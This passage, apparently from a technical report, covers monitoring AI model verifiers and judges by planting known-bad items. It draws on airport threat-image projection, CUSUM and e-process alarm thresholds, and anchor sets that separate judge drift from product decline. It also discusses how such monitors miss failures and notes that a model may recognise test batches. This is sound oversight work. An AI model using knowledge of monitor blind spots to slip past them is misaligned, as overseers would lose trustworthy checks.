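The screener correctly rejected a harmless planted item, but the rejection set off the response to a real threat, and that response caused the damage. Removal therefore has to work after either verdict. If the verifier approves a known-bad item, the system might merge faulty code or pay a false invoice, and if it rejects one, the system might lock an account or open a security investigation.

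One solution is a gate that checks every item against the ledger before the verdict takes effect. If the ledger does not respond, the gate should hold approved items back. Rejections are harder because delaying the response to a real threat is also dangerous, so staff need a second way to look up items that does not depend on the gate. The operator can further limit the damage by making test items harmless, with fake credentials or an address that leads nowhere. A daily comparison of test items inserted with test items removed will reveal any left in the stream.

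Planted items also distort statistics if they stay in the data. A verifier with a 90% catch rate and a 0.5% false rejection rate will reject about 14 of 1,000 real items if 1% of them are bad. If the operator adds 20 known-bad items, the verifier will reject about 18 of those too, and the overall rejection rate will rise from 1.4% to 3.1%. A manager who saw only the overall rate could conclude that the quality of the real work had fallen sharply.

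The operator has to remove planted items from logs and copies as well as from the queue, because developers may use past verdicts to train the next verifier or the next version of the evaluated system. If the verifier wrongly approved a known-bad item and the item stays in the logs as "approved", the next model may learn that the fault is acceptable. If the item stays in with its correct label, the next verifier may memorize it.

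### How much data one screener's score needs

A screener who happens to get easy projections will score better than an equally able colleague who gets hard ones. Buser and colleagues measured how quickly such luck evens out. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed across all screeners. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

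*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it fitted the airport's data well. On average, 125 projections gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that number would raise reliability to about 0.82, so each further gain requires many more projections.

| Reliability | Projections needed in first half-year | Projections needed in eighth half-year | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
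| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. At the airport's projection rate, the average of 214 projections corresponds to about 7,400 bags. In the last half-year, no screener had the 728 projections needed for 0.9.

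The requirement rose because, as the average detection rate climbed towards and past 90%, the differences between screeners shrank and it took more data to tell them apart. The data could not show whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The recommended remedy is to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

These figures are for determining which screener is better. An operator with a single model verifier needs to know whether the verifier's catch rate has changed, and the number of items required depends on the margin of error. Such an operator has the advantage of testing only one verifier. The airport divided its projections among hundreds of people, while one verifier judging every bag would have received about 820 a day.

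Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's projection score raised the odds of finding the real item by nearly half. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, less than their projection scores would suggest. The artificial look of some projected threats may partly explain this, although Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that it had only a small effect on detection. The scores are therefore better for ranking screeners or following a trend than for estimating how many real threats get through.

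### Planting bad items changes what people find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, members of the same group repeated the experiment with X-ray images of bags. The miss rate was 20% when half the bags contained a target and 46% when 2% did. Training does not remove this "prevalence effect": Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in newly trained officers.

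*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes one explanation for why people miss rare targets, which involves two thresholds. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may also stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a newer explanation, that people's attention drifts from the task more often.

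Planted items make targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people find the real ones. In the first experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of 250 ordinary trials contained a T. For about half the students, one block also had 50 planted trials scattered through it, each with a T that was circled on the screen after the student answered. With these trials added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms did not rise significantly. In a later experiment with two possible targets and a more crowded screen, planted trials raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people were less likely to finish a search without looking at the target.

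When every planted trial contained the same one of two targets, the benefit did not extend to the other target. An airport that projected only images of guns might therefore raise its average score by detecting more guns, without getting any better at detecting knives. The students' targets were also simple letters, and planting raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, which is much higher than the rate airports use.

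Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker's task produced so few false alarms that a small increase would have been hard to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

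Feedback can make people more or less willing to report a target. In the studies Caruso and colleagues review, people who get feedback on every item mostly learn that they were right to report nothing, and become more reluctant to report a target. Without feedback, this shift is often weaker, and in some classification tasks people start to count more doubtful cases as targets. When feedback comes only during bursts of frequent targets, people overestimate how common targets are and stay more willing to report them. Threat image projection may work similarly, because it gives screeners regular feedback on threats they would otherwise rarely see.

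A catch rate measured with planted items therefore describes how people perform when planted items are present. If an airport stopped projecting fake threats, its screeners might find fewer real ones, and the airport would no longer have the score that could have revealed the decline. Changing the projection rate can also change the score, so the operator should record both together.

### Whether models have a prevalence effect

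These experiments tested people, and the results do not carry over directly to models. A model that judges each item in a fresh context, with fixed weights and instructions, receives no information about how common bad items are in the stream. Its chance of rejecting a given item is the same whether 1% or 50% of the others are bad, so planted items cannot change how it judges real ones.

This no longer holds if the model gets information about other items, for example because it judges several at once, is shown its own recent verdicts, or is retrained on its past decisions. We can't tell from the experiments on people whether such a model would pass bad items more often when they are rare, or whether planted items would counteract this. An operator can test it by running the same 100 known-bad items through the verifier twice, once mixed with 9,900 good items and once with 100 good items,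 and comparing the catch rates.

The software around the model can create a similar problem if it adjusts the rejection threshold to keep the overall rejection rate constant. Planted bad items then use up some of the rejections, so the verifier lets more real bad items through.

### Live planting compared with scheduled tests

Instead of planting items live, the operator can run a fixed test on a schedule outside the stream. This is easier, because the operator can run hundreds of items at once without needing a gate to keep them away from users or worrying that a dangerous one will take effect. But a nightly test can leave a failure undetected for most of a day, and scheduled tests usually bypass the software that delivers real work.

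| Fault | Items planted in the stream | Scheduled test that calls the verifier directly |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model, and it catches fewer bad items | Visible once enough results have accumulated | Visible at the next run |
| The live system cuts off long documents | Visible if some planted items are long | Not visible |
| The verifier times out at busy hours, and the software approves by default | Visible if items arrive at those hours | Not visible |
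| Some work goes around the verifier | Visible only if items enter before the paths divide | Not visible |
| The system ignores rejections | Visible only if the operator checks what happens after the verdict | Not visible |

A scheduled test is also harder to keep blind. People usually know when they are taking one, and a model may be able to tell from a batch of unusual items. For people, the prevalence effect adds another bias. Screeners miss far fewer targets in a test where half the items are bad than they do at work.

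Covert tests at airports send a real object through the whole checkpoint, so they can test hand searches and pat-downs, which projection cannot. They also guard against a bad habit that projection can encourage, where a screener who raises an alarm and learns that no threat was projected may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. But covert tests take much more effort. Buser and colleagues had about a thousand projections for every covert test in their analysis. The equivalent in a model pipeline would be for a tester to submit a bad item from an ordinary account, without using the planting software.

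Live planting and scheduled tests are most informative when they share some items. If the verifier catches an error in the scheduled test but repeatedly misses the same error in the live stream, the operator should look first at the software that delivers work to the verifier.

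## Counting errors and setting the trip threshold

Suppose a verifier makes 1,000 real decisions a day on a stream in which 1% of items are bad. It normally catches 95% of bad items, so about one gets through every two days. The operator also plants 20 known-bad items a day. Then the supplier changes the model, and the catch rate falls to 80%. About two real bad items now get through every day, four times as many as before. The operator can't see those misses, but can see that the verifier now misses about four planted items a day instead of one. Because the daily number varies by chance, the operator needs a rule for how many misses should trip the breaker.

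### How precisely planted items measure the catch rate

On a typical normal day, the verifier catches 19 of the 20 planted items. The estimated catch rate is 95%, but verifiers with other catch rates could easily produce the same result. The textbook 95% interval for a catch rate *ĉ* measured on *n* items is

*ĉ* ± 1.96 √(*ĉ*(1 − *ĉ*)/*n*).

Here the formula's interval runs from 85% to 105%, and a rate above 100% is impossible. The formula works poorly for small samples and for rates near 100%. Edwin Wilson's alternative gives 76% to 99%, so one day's result fits both the healthy verifier and the degraded one. After five days with 95 catches out of 100, Wilson's interval is 89% to 98%, and after 30 days with 570 out of 600 it is 93% to 96.5%. Five days of data would usually distinguish 95% from 80%, but a degraded verifier would let through ten real bad items in that time.

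When the verifier has caught all *n* planted items, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of *n* catches in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. At 20 items a day, three days without a miss still allow a miss rate near 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the verifier misses a type of tripwire item at most once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 catches in a row, or 150 days.

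These calculations assume each item is a new, random example of the errors that matter. By the rule of three, the 978 correct verdicts in *The Kitchen Loop* would put the gate's miss rate below about 0.3%, but those verdicts came from only six items.

### From planted errors to real ones

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. Programmers had already used planted bugs for training, an idea they took from radar systems that tested whether operators were paying attention. If testers find *s* of *S* planted errors and also find *n* real ones, Mills's estimate of the total number of real errors is

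*nS*/*s*.

Over 20 normal days, the verifier in the example catches 380 of 400 planted items and 190 real bad ones. The estimated number of real bad items is 190 × 400/380 = 200, of which ten got through. To get the count of 190, people have to check every real item the verifier rejected, because some of them were good. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, that is about 290 items.

The method assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Suppose the verifier still catches 95% of planted items but only 80% of real ones. It then rejects 160 of the 200 real bad items and misses 40, but the formula gives a total of 168, which implies only about eight misses. The estimate has fallen from ten to eight while the true number has quadrupled, so an operator who relied on it would think fewer errors were getting through.

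Another method estimates the share of bad items from the pass rate, without anyone checking the rejected items. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now use it for model judges. Let *R* be the share of items the verifier rejects, or one minus the pass rate. As before, *p* is the share of bad items in the stream, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Then *R* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for *p* gives

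*p* = (*R* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

The healthy verifier rejects 1.445% of real items. With *c* = 95% and *f* = 0.5%, the formula correctly gives 1% bad items. If the catch rate then falls to 80% and the operator keeps using 95%, the estimate drops to 0.84%, which wrongly suggests that the work has improved.

Errors in the false rejection rate matter even more here, because nearly all the items are good. If *f* is really 1% and the operator assumes 0.5%, the estimated share of bad items will be 1.5% instead of 1%. Measuring *f* to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 known-good items, so 20 planted items a day are too few for this correction when bad items are so rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval for the corrected estimate when the error rates come from a labelled sample.

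*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model correctly classifies 87.1% of matching criticisms and 96.8% of non-matching ones. With these rates, the correction lowers a raw match rate of 5% to about 2%, because many of the apparent matches are the model's errors, but it hardly changes a raw rate of 20%.

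The formula also requires *c* to be larger than *f*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that this means the judge has to do better than guessing. If the two rates are close, the denominator is small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case in a live system, where a model checking AI agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it reported no failures, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the verifier rejects nothing, *R* = 0 and the corrected estimate is zero or negative, and no formula can recover the bad items from the pass rate.

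### Tripping on a single miss or a daily count

The simplest breaker trips on any miss. But a healthy verifier with a 95% catch rate has only a 36% chance of catching all 20 planted items, so this breaker would trip falsely on 64% of normal days.

The same rule can work for tripwire items. If a healthy verifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one, 20 items a day will cause a false trip about once every 50 days, and two a day about once every 500. A verifier that starts approving everything will fail the next one. For harder items, the operator has to count misses. The table compares daily thresholds for the 20 items in the example.

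| Misses in one day that trip the breaker | Normal days with a false trip | Average time between false trips | Degraded days that cause a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 64% | 1.6 days | 99% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 13 days | 79% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 63 days | 59% |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 390 days | 37% |

A threshold of four misses a day counts each day separately, so a verifier that misses three items every day for a week will never trip it. The threshold otherwise looks like a reasonable compromise.

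An operator might instead combine all the results so far and test every day whether the catch rate has fallen, using the conventional 5% significance level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but repeating the test raises the chance of at least one. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe analysed this problem in 1969 and calculated exact results for yes-or-no outcomes, such as catches and misses. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments.

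| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm becomes certain. Li found the same problem in monitoring model judges, where a rolling 5% test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. Ten tests at about 1.06% each, or 20 at 0.75%, keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But researchers have to decide in advance how many tests they will do. Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, argued in 1974 that a trial's protocol should specify the number and timing of the tests, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Unlike a trial, a breaker may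 run for years with no set end date, so its operator needs a rule that doesn't require one.

### The Westgard rules

Staff in clinical laboratories measure a control sample repeatedly and calculate the mean and standard deviation, *s*, of the results. They then compare each new control result with those figures to decide whether to stop work. In *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, James Westgard explains the combination of rules that he and his colleagues published in 1981.

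| Rule | Staff reject the run when |
|---|---|
| 1:3s | One result is more than 3*s* from the mean |
| 2:2s | Two results in a row are beyond the same 2*s* limit |
| R:4s | In one run, one result is more than 2*s* above the mean and another more than 2*s* below it |
| 4:1s | Four results in a row are beyond the same 1*s* limit |
| 10:x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean |

The 1:3s rule detects sudden large errors, R:4s detects an increase in scatter, and the rules about consecutive results detect smaller shifts that persist. Each rule alone rarely causes a false alarm. If staff rejected every run with a result beyond 2*s*, they would reject 9% of good runs with two control measurements per run and almost 18% with four. A 3*s* limit alone reduces false rejections to about 1% but misses more real errors. Westgard recommends aiming to detect at least 90% of medically important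 errors while rejecting no more than 5% of good runs.

In the original scheme, a result beyond 2*s* was a warning to check the other rules. Sten Westgard (2025), in *What we get rong about Westgard Rules*, advises laboratories to drop the warning, because modern laboratories run so many tests that it goes off constantly. Many staff respond by measuring the control again, and then again with fresh material, until it passes. In his surveys of 700 to 900 laboratories, which *Internal quality control* summarises, the share using the 2*s* rule rose from 55% in 2017 to 59% in 2021.

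The rules need adjusting for planted items. The example verifier misses one item a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97, so four misses in a day exceed the upper 3*s* limit of 3.9. If daily misses followed a bell curve, a healthy verifier would exceed that limit on 0.13% of days. It actually does so on 1.6% of days, about twelve times as often, because the distribution of rare events has a longer upper tail than a bell curve does. The operator should therefore calculate limits from the binomial distribution, as in the table of daily counts.

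Combining rules still improves detection. A breaker that trips at five misses in a day has a 60% chance of detecting the drop to 80% within two days. Adding a second rule, which trips the breaker after at least three misses on each of two consecutive days, raises that chance to 78% but shortens the average time between false trips from 390 days to about 130.

Sten Westgard also warns against using the ranges that manufacturers supply with control material. They are often so wide that a nominal 3*s* limit is really a 6*s* limit, and errors reach patients unnoticed. An operator would make the same mistake with a model verifier by treating the supplier's advertised catch rate as its normal rate. If the supplier advertises 85% and the verifier achieves 95% on the operator's work, a fall to 85% would look fine.

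### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses all the recent results instead of starting again each day. The operator chooses two catch rates, here 95% for a normal verifier and 80% for a degraded one, and keeps a running score that starts at zero. The result on each planted item changes the score according to how much more likely that result is from a degraded verifier than from a normal one.

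The degraded verifier misses 20% of planted items and the healthy one misses 5%. A miss is therefore four times as likely after the drop, so each miss adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score. A catch is slightly less likely after the drop, so each catch changes the score by ln(0.80/0.95), or −0.17. If a catch would take the score below zero, the operator sets it to zero. The breaker trips when the score reaches ln 1,000, or 6.91.

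About eight catches cancel one miss. The breaker therefore trips after five misses in a row, six within 14 items, seven within 23 or ten within 50. The operator does not have to choose in advance whether to look at the last 14 items or the last 50.

While the verifier is healthy, the score falls by 0.09 per item on average and so stays close to zero. After the drop, it rises by

0.20 × 1.39 − 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.14

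per item, so it needs roughly 50 items, or 2.5 days, to reach 6.91. About five real bad items pass in that time.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that a threshold of ln 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 planted items between false trips, or 50 days in the example. They also note that this guarantee can be very conservative for a CUSUM, and directly calculating the averages for this verifier shows how conservative it is here.

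| Threshold | Guaranteed average between false trips | Calculated average between false trips | Average delay after a drop to 80% | Real bad items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 10 | At least 10 items | 140 items (7 days) | 14 items | 1.4 |
| ln 100 | At least 100 items | 1,800 items (3 months) | 30 items | 3.0 |
| ln 1,000 | At least 1,000 items | 18,000 items (2.5 years) | 47 items | 4.7 |

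A CUSUM with the ln 100 threshold does better than the daily rule of four misses. It trips falsely every 91 days instead of every 63, and detects the drop after 1.5 days on average instead of 1.7.

The calculated averages depend on the normal catch rate being right. If the true rate is 93% rather than 95%, the average number of items between false trips at a threshold of ln 1,000 falls from 18,000 to about 2,300. Even 30 days of data is not enough to distinguish the two rates reliably, so a new breaker will often trip more or less frequently than its operator intended.

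Small declines take longer to detect. If the catch rate falls to 90%, the same CUSUM takes roughly 350 planted items, or two and a half weeks, to trip. About 18 bad items pass in that time, more than three times as many as after the larger drop, though half of them would have passed even without the decline. A second CUSUM tuned to 90% can shorten the delay, but each planted item provides only about a seventh as much evidence for distinguishing 90% from 95% as for distinguishing 80% from 95%. An operator who needs to find small declines quickly has to plant more items.

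### Evidence that may be checked at any time

There is another way to understand the CUSUM's scores, as the results of a bet. Suppose a gambler doubts that the verifier still catches 95% of planted items and stakes one dollar against it. Each miss multiplies the gambler's money by 4, and each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the catch rate is still 95%, the average multiplier is

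0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × (0.80/0.95) = 1.

The bet is fair, so the gambler cannot expect to make money, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. If they get rich anyway, that is evidence that the catch rate has fallen.

The gambler's money is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero and whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory of testing on such bets. Its main tool is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has changed, the chance that an e-process starting at 1 will *ever* reach 1/*α* is at most *α*. A breaker that trips when one dollar has grown to 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever tripping falsely, even if the operator checks it after every item for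 years.

This guarantee is much stronger than the CUSUM's, but a single bet responds very slowly to a late change. Suppose the verifier works normally for 100 days and then degrades. By then the gambler has almost certainly lost nearly everything, because the natural logarithm of their money has fallen by about 1.9 a day. After the change, it rises by 2.8 a day. The gambler needs 67 days to get back to $1 and another 2.5 days to reach $1,000, and about 140 bad items pass in the meantime.

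The remedy is to start a new one-dollar bet at every planted item. One bet will then always have started just after the change, so it has no earlier losses to recover. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes each e-process as "responsible for detecting a change" at one point in time. The CUSUM has the same effect without tracking thousands of bets separately. It follows only the most successful bet, and resetting the score to zero amounts to replacing a losing bet with a new one-dollar bet.

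The restarting version no longer guarantees that a false trip will probably never happen. It instead controls the average time between false trips, which suits a breaker that people can reset. Shin and colleagues show that an operator can keep the stronger guarantee by dividing a single dollar among all future bets. Later bets then start with less money, so the detection delay grows with the time the verifier has worked normally, but only logarithmically.

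They also describe the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up all the bets instead of following the best one. At the same threshold, it never trips later than the CUSUM and has the same guaranteed average interval between false trips. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the operator cannot model normal results well enough to calculate a lower threshold for the CUSUM.

Both guarantees hold if, while the verifier is healthy, its chance of missing the next planted item is never above 5%, whatever has happened so far. The items don't all have to be equally difficult. Drawing each one at random from a mixed stock meets the condition if the verifier misses 5% of the stock on average. Planting all the hardest items in the same week breaks the condition and could trip the breaker even though nothing has changed.

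### Known-good items and separate classes of error

The operator can run another CUSUM on known-good items. Suppose the false rejection rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. Each false rejection then adds ln 10 to the score, because it is ten times as likely as before, and each correct acceptance adds ln(0.95/0.995), or about −0.05. With 20 known-good items a day and a threshold of ln 1,000, the breaker would trip after about 97 items, or five days.

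The real stream would give an earlier warning because 99% of it is good. Rejections would jump from about 14 a day to 59, which an operator would notice at once. The operator could not tell from that number whether the verifier had become stricter or the work had got worse, but known-good items help distinguish the two. If the verifier has only become stricter, the items it still approves are no more dangerous than before, so the operator may prefer to have people review the rejections and leave automatic approval running.

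Known-bad items may also need separate scores for different classes of error. Suppose the 20 daily items are divided equally among ten classes, and the verifier's catch rate falls to 80% in one of them. The overall catch rate is then 93.5%, and a CUSUM on the combined results would take more than 100 days to trip. A CUSUM for that class alone would trip after about 47 items, or 23 days at two items a day. If the verifier stopped catching that class entirely, the separate CUSUM would trip after five misses, or 2.5 days, and the combined one after about five days. Li similarly found that a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

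If each item belongs to only one class, running ten CUSUMs instead of one does not weaken the guarantee much. Each class has on average at most one false trip per 1,000 of its own items, which adds up to roughly one per 1,000 planted items overall. The guarantee can weaken more if one item updates several scores, such as when the verifier rates it for both accuracy and safety. A common solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of scores. Li uses it to set separate thresholds for each quality the judge rates and each direction its ratings could move.

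Each class can have its own normal rate and threshold. If the verifier normally catches 99% of leaked passwords and the operator wants to detect a fall to 90%, each miss should add ln 10 instead of ln 4. The operator may also choose a lower threshold for passwords than for, say, misleading code comments, because a leaked password can do more damage.

### What a false trip and a late trip cost

If people have to make all 1,000 daily decisions during a one-day suspension and each takes five minutes, a false trip creates 83 hours of work. When false trips are frequent, staff also learn to reset the breaker without investigating, much as laboratory staff repeat a control until it passes.

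The cost of a late trip depends on how many bad items pass before it. The average number is

delay in planted items × real decisions per planted item × share of bad items × miss rate.

At a threshold of ln 1,000, this is 47 × 50 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 4.7. A look-back may find some of those items, but only after the verifier has approved them.

A breaker's chance of eventually detecting a fault can therefore be a misleading measure of its quality. *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution* gives a laboratory example, a method that monitors patients' own results instead of control samples. The method always detected a simulated 12% error, but it took an average of 109 affected samples in busy periods and 429 in quiet ones. Setting separate limits for the two periods cut the quiet-period average to 143 but raised the busy-period average to 236.

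To choose a threshold, the operator has to measure the two costs in the same unit. Suppose the verifier's catch rate falls to 80% twice a year and the operator repairs it each time.

| Threshold | False trips per year | Real bad items passed before correct trips, per year |
|---|---|---|
| ln 10 | 52 | 2.8 |
| ln 100 | 4 | 6.1 |
| ln 1,000 | 0.4 | 9.3 |

Lowering the threshold from ln 1,000 to ln 100 causes 3.6 more false trips a year and stops about 3.3 bad items. This change is worthwhile if a bad item costs more than about one false trip. Lowering the threshold again to ln 10 stops another 3.3 bad items but causes 48 more false trips, so it is worthwhile only if a bad item costs at least about 15 times as much as a false trip. An operator whose verifier approves changes to a website's colour scheme would probably choose ln 1,000. If the verifier approves payments and a bad one could cost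 a month's wages, ln 100 or even ln 10 may be cheaper.

These figures depend on how often the verifier degrades, which the operator of a new system will not know. If it degraded ten times a year instead of twice, a faster breaker would keep five times as many bad items from getting through, for the same number of false trips. After a few months, the operator can recalculate the threshold using the observed rates of degradation and false trips.

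The operator can also shorten the delay by planting more items instead of lowering the threshold. With 40 a day instead of 20, a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1,000 would detect the drop in little more than a day, after about 2.3 bad items had passed. False trips would be twice as frequent, but still only about one every 15 months. But the operator would have to pay for 20 more verdicts a day and would wear out the stock of items twice as fast.

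The number of planted items should rise with the volume of real work. If the stream grows to 3,000 decisions a day and the operator still plants 20 items, the delay remains 2.3 days, but about 14 bad items pass instead of five. Laboratories long made the same mistake by running controls once a day or once a shift, however many patients they tested. *Analytical Sigma metrics* credits Curt Parvin with a 2008 model that made it possible to decide how often to run controls based on the risk to patients. The model was so complicated that hardly anyone used it until other researchers turned its equations into charts about ten years later.

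## Telling a changed verifier from a changed stream

When a verifier starts to reject more work, an operator can't tell why from the rejections alone. The evaluated system may be doing worse work or receiving harder tasks. The verifier may have become stricter, or people may have changed their minds about what counts as good. An operator who guesses wrong may roll back a product that was working well or try to fix a verifier that was right.

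### Four causes of a falling score

A change in the mix of work is easy to mistake for a decline in quality. Suppose a verifier passes 99% of domestic invoices and 90% of foreign ones. If the foreign share grows from 10% to 30%, the overall pass rate falls from 98.1% to 96.3%, even though neither kind of invoice has got worse and the verifier judges both as before.

Fixed planted items can help tell a changed verifier from a changed stream because, apart from chance, their results change only if the verifier or the software that feeds it changes.

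| What changed | Pass rate on real work | Results on fixed planted items | Error rates on freshly labelled real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work got worse | Falls | Same | Same, if the errors are of familiar kinds |
| The mix shifted to harder items | Usually falls | Same | May rise |
| The verifier became stricter | Falls | More false rejections | More false rejections |
| People's standards became stricter | Same, until someone updates the verifier | Same, against the old labels | More missed bad items |

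A steady score on planted items therefore shows only that the verifier performs as well as before on the kinds of work those items contain. If the foreign invoices contain a type of fraud that the verifier rarely catches, its catch rate on real work falls, but its score on planted domestic invoices stays the same.

Fixed items can't reveal a change in standards either. If a company bans a software library it used to allow, the verifier may keep approving it. Those approvals match the old labels but are now wrong. If the team then updates the verifier's instructions, its verdicts on the planted items will stop matching the labels, because the labels are out of date.

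### Li's anchor set and two alarms

Li describes a detailed method for telling a changed verifier from changed work. It monitors an AI product by scoring its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A cheap model scores every answer, and a strong language model, the judge, scores only a sample to save money. The main alarm goes off when there is enough evidence that one of these qualities, within one topic, has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level on a scale from 0 to 1.

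A second alarm uses an anchor set, which people labelled before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the software draws one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. If the judge's score is *y* and the human label is *h*, both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2.

A gap of 0.5 means the judge agrees with the human label, and a larger gap means the judge is more generous. The judge scores all the anchors once at the start, and the average gap becomes the baseline *b*, so a judge that has always been a little generous doesn't trigger an alarm.

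Each new gap updates two e-processes, the running bets described in the previous section, for each quality. One bets that the judge has become harsher, and each re-scored anchor multiplies its money by

1 + *λ*(*b* − *g*),

where the stake *λ* depends only on earlier results. With a baseline of 0.55 and a stake of 1, a gap of 0.45 increases the money by 10%. The other bets that the judge has become more lenient. Five qualities make ten bets, and the alarm goes off when any of them turns $1 into $100. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false anchor alarm at or below 10%.

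The product cannot affect the anchor alarm, but a harsher judge can set off both alarms, because it also gives lower scores to new answers. After a main alarm, the software therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window, before it blames the product. It then gives one of these verdicts:

- **None:** neither alarm has gone off.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm went off alone, before the main alarm, or within the guard window after it.
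- **System:** the main alarm went off and the guard window passed without an anchor alarm.

If the main alarm goes off at item 700 and the anchor alarm at item 800, a guard window of 50 items gives the verdict "system" and a window of 150 gives "judge". The intended verdict is "judge" when both the product and the judge have changed, because the team cannot rely on a changed judge's scores to assess the product.

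### How many anchors the method needs

Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and Li ran each main condition with 60 random seeds. In one test, a newer Gemini version replaced the judge.

| Anchors in the set | Judge re-scores one every | Change found, assistant answers | Change found, summaries |
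|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 runs (7%) | 4 of 60 runs (7%) |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 900 items left after the change, the judge re-scores about 45 anchors at the lowest rate and 180 at the highest. The new version moved average scores by at most 0.07, and 45 results are usually too few to reveal a shift that small. Even at the highest rate, detection took a median of 498 items for answers and 555 for summaries. That rate, one anchor for every five real items, is also ten times the planting rate in the previous section's example.

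The perfect score probably reflects a little luck. The same set-up found the change in 97% of runs when Li compared it with other detectors, which would fit a count that excludes two alarms raised before the change.

With too few anchors, the method can also blame the product for a change in the judge. Li lowered the judge's scores artificially by about 0.25 and used a guard window of 50 items. These are the verdicts for assistant answers, with 60 runs in each cell:

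| What changed | 200 anchors, one every 5 items | 50 anchors, one every 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 none, 2 judge | 60 none |
| The product | 17 none, 41 system, 2 judge | 20 none, 40 system |
| The judge | 60 judge | 48 system, 12 judge |
| Both | 60 judge | 50 system, 10 judge |

With the smaller set, the harsher scores set off the main alarm about 300 items before the anchor alarm. The team would have looked for a fault in a healthy product in 48 of 60 runs, and in 58 of 60 on the summaries.

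A longer guard window prevents some of these mistakes. Li also made the judge harsher by telling it to score strictly and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. With 200 anchors, a 50-item window led to the wrong verdict in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers, and a 300-item window did so in 10. On summaries, where the strict instructions lowered scores more, the errors fell from five to none. However, the longer window can make the operator wait up to 300 items longer to learn that the product really has got worse.

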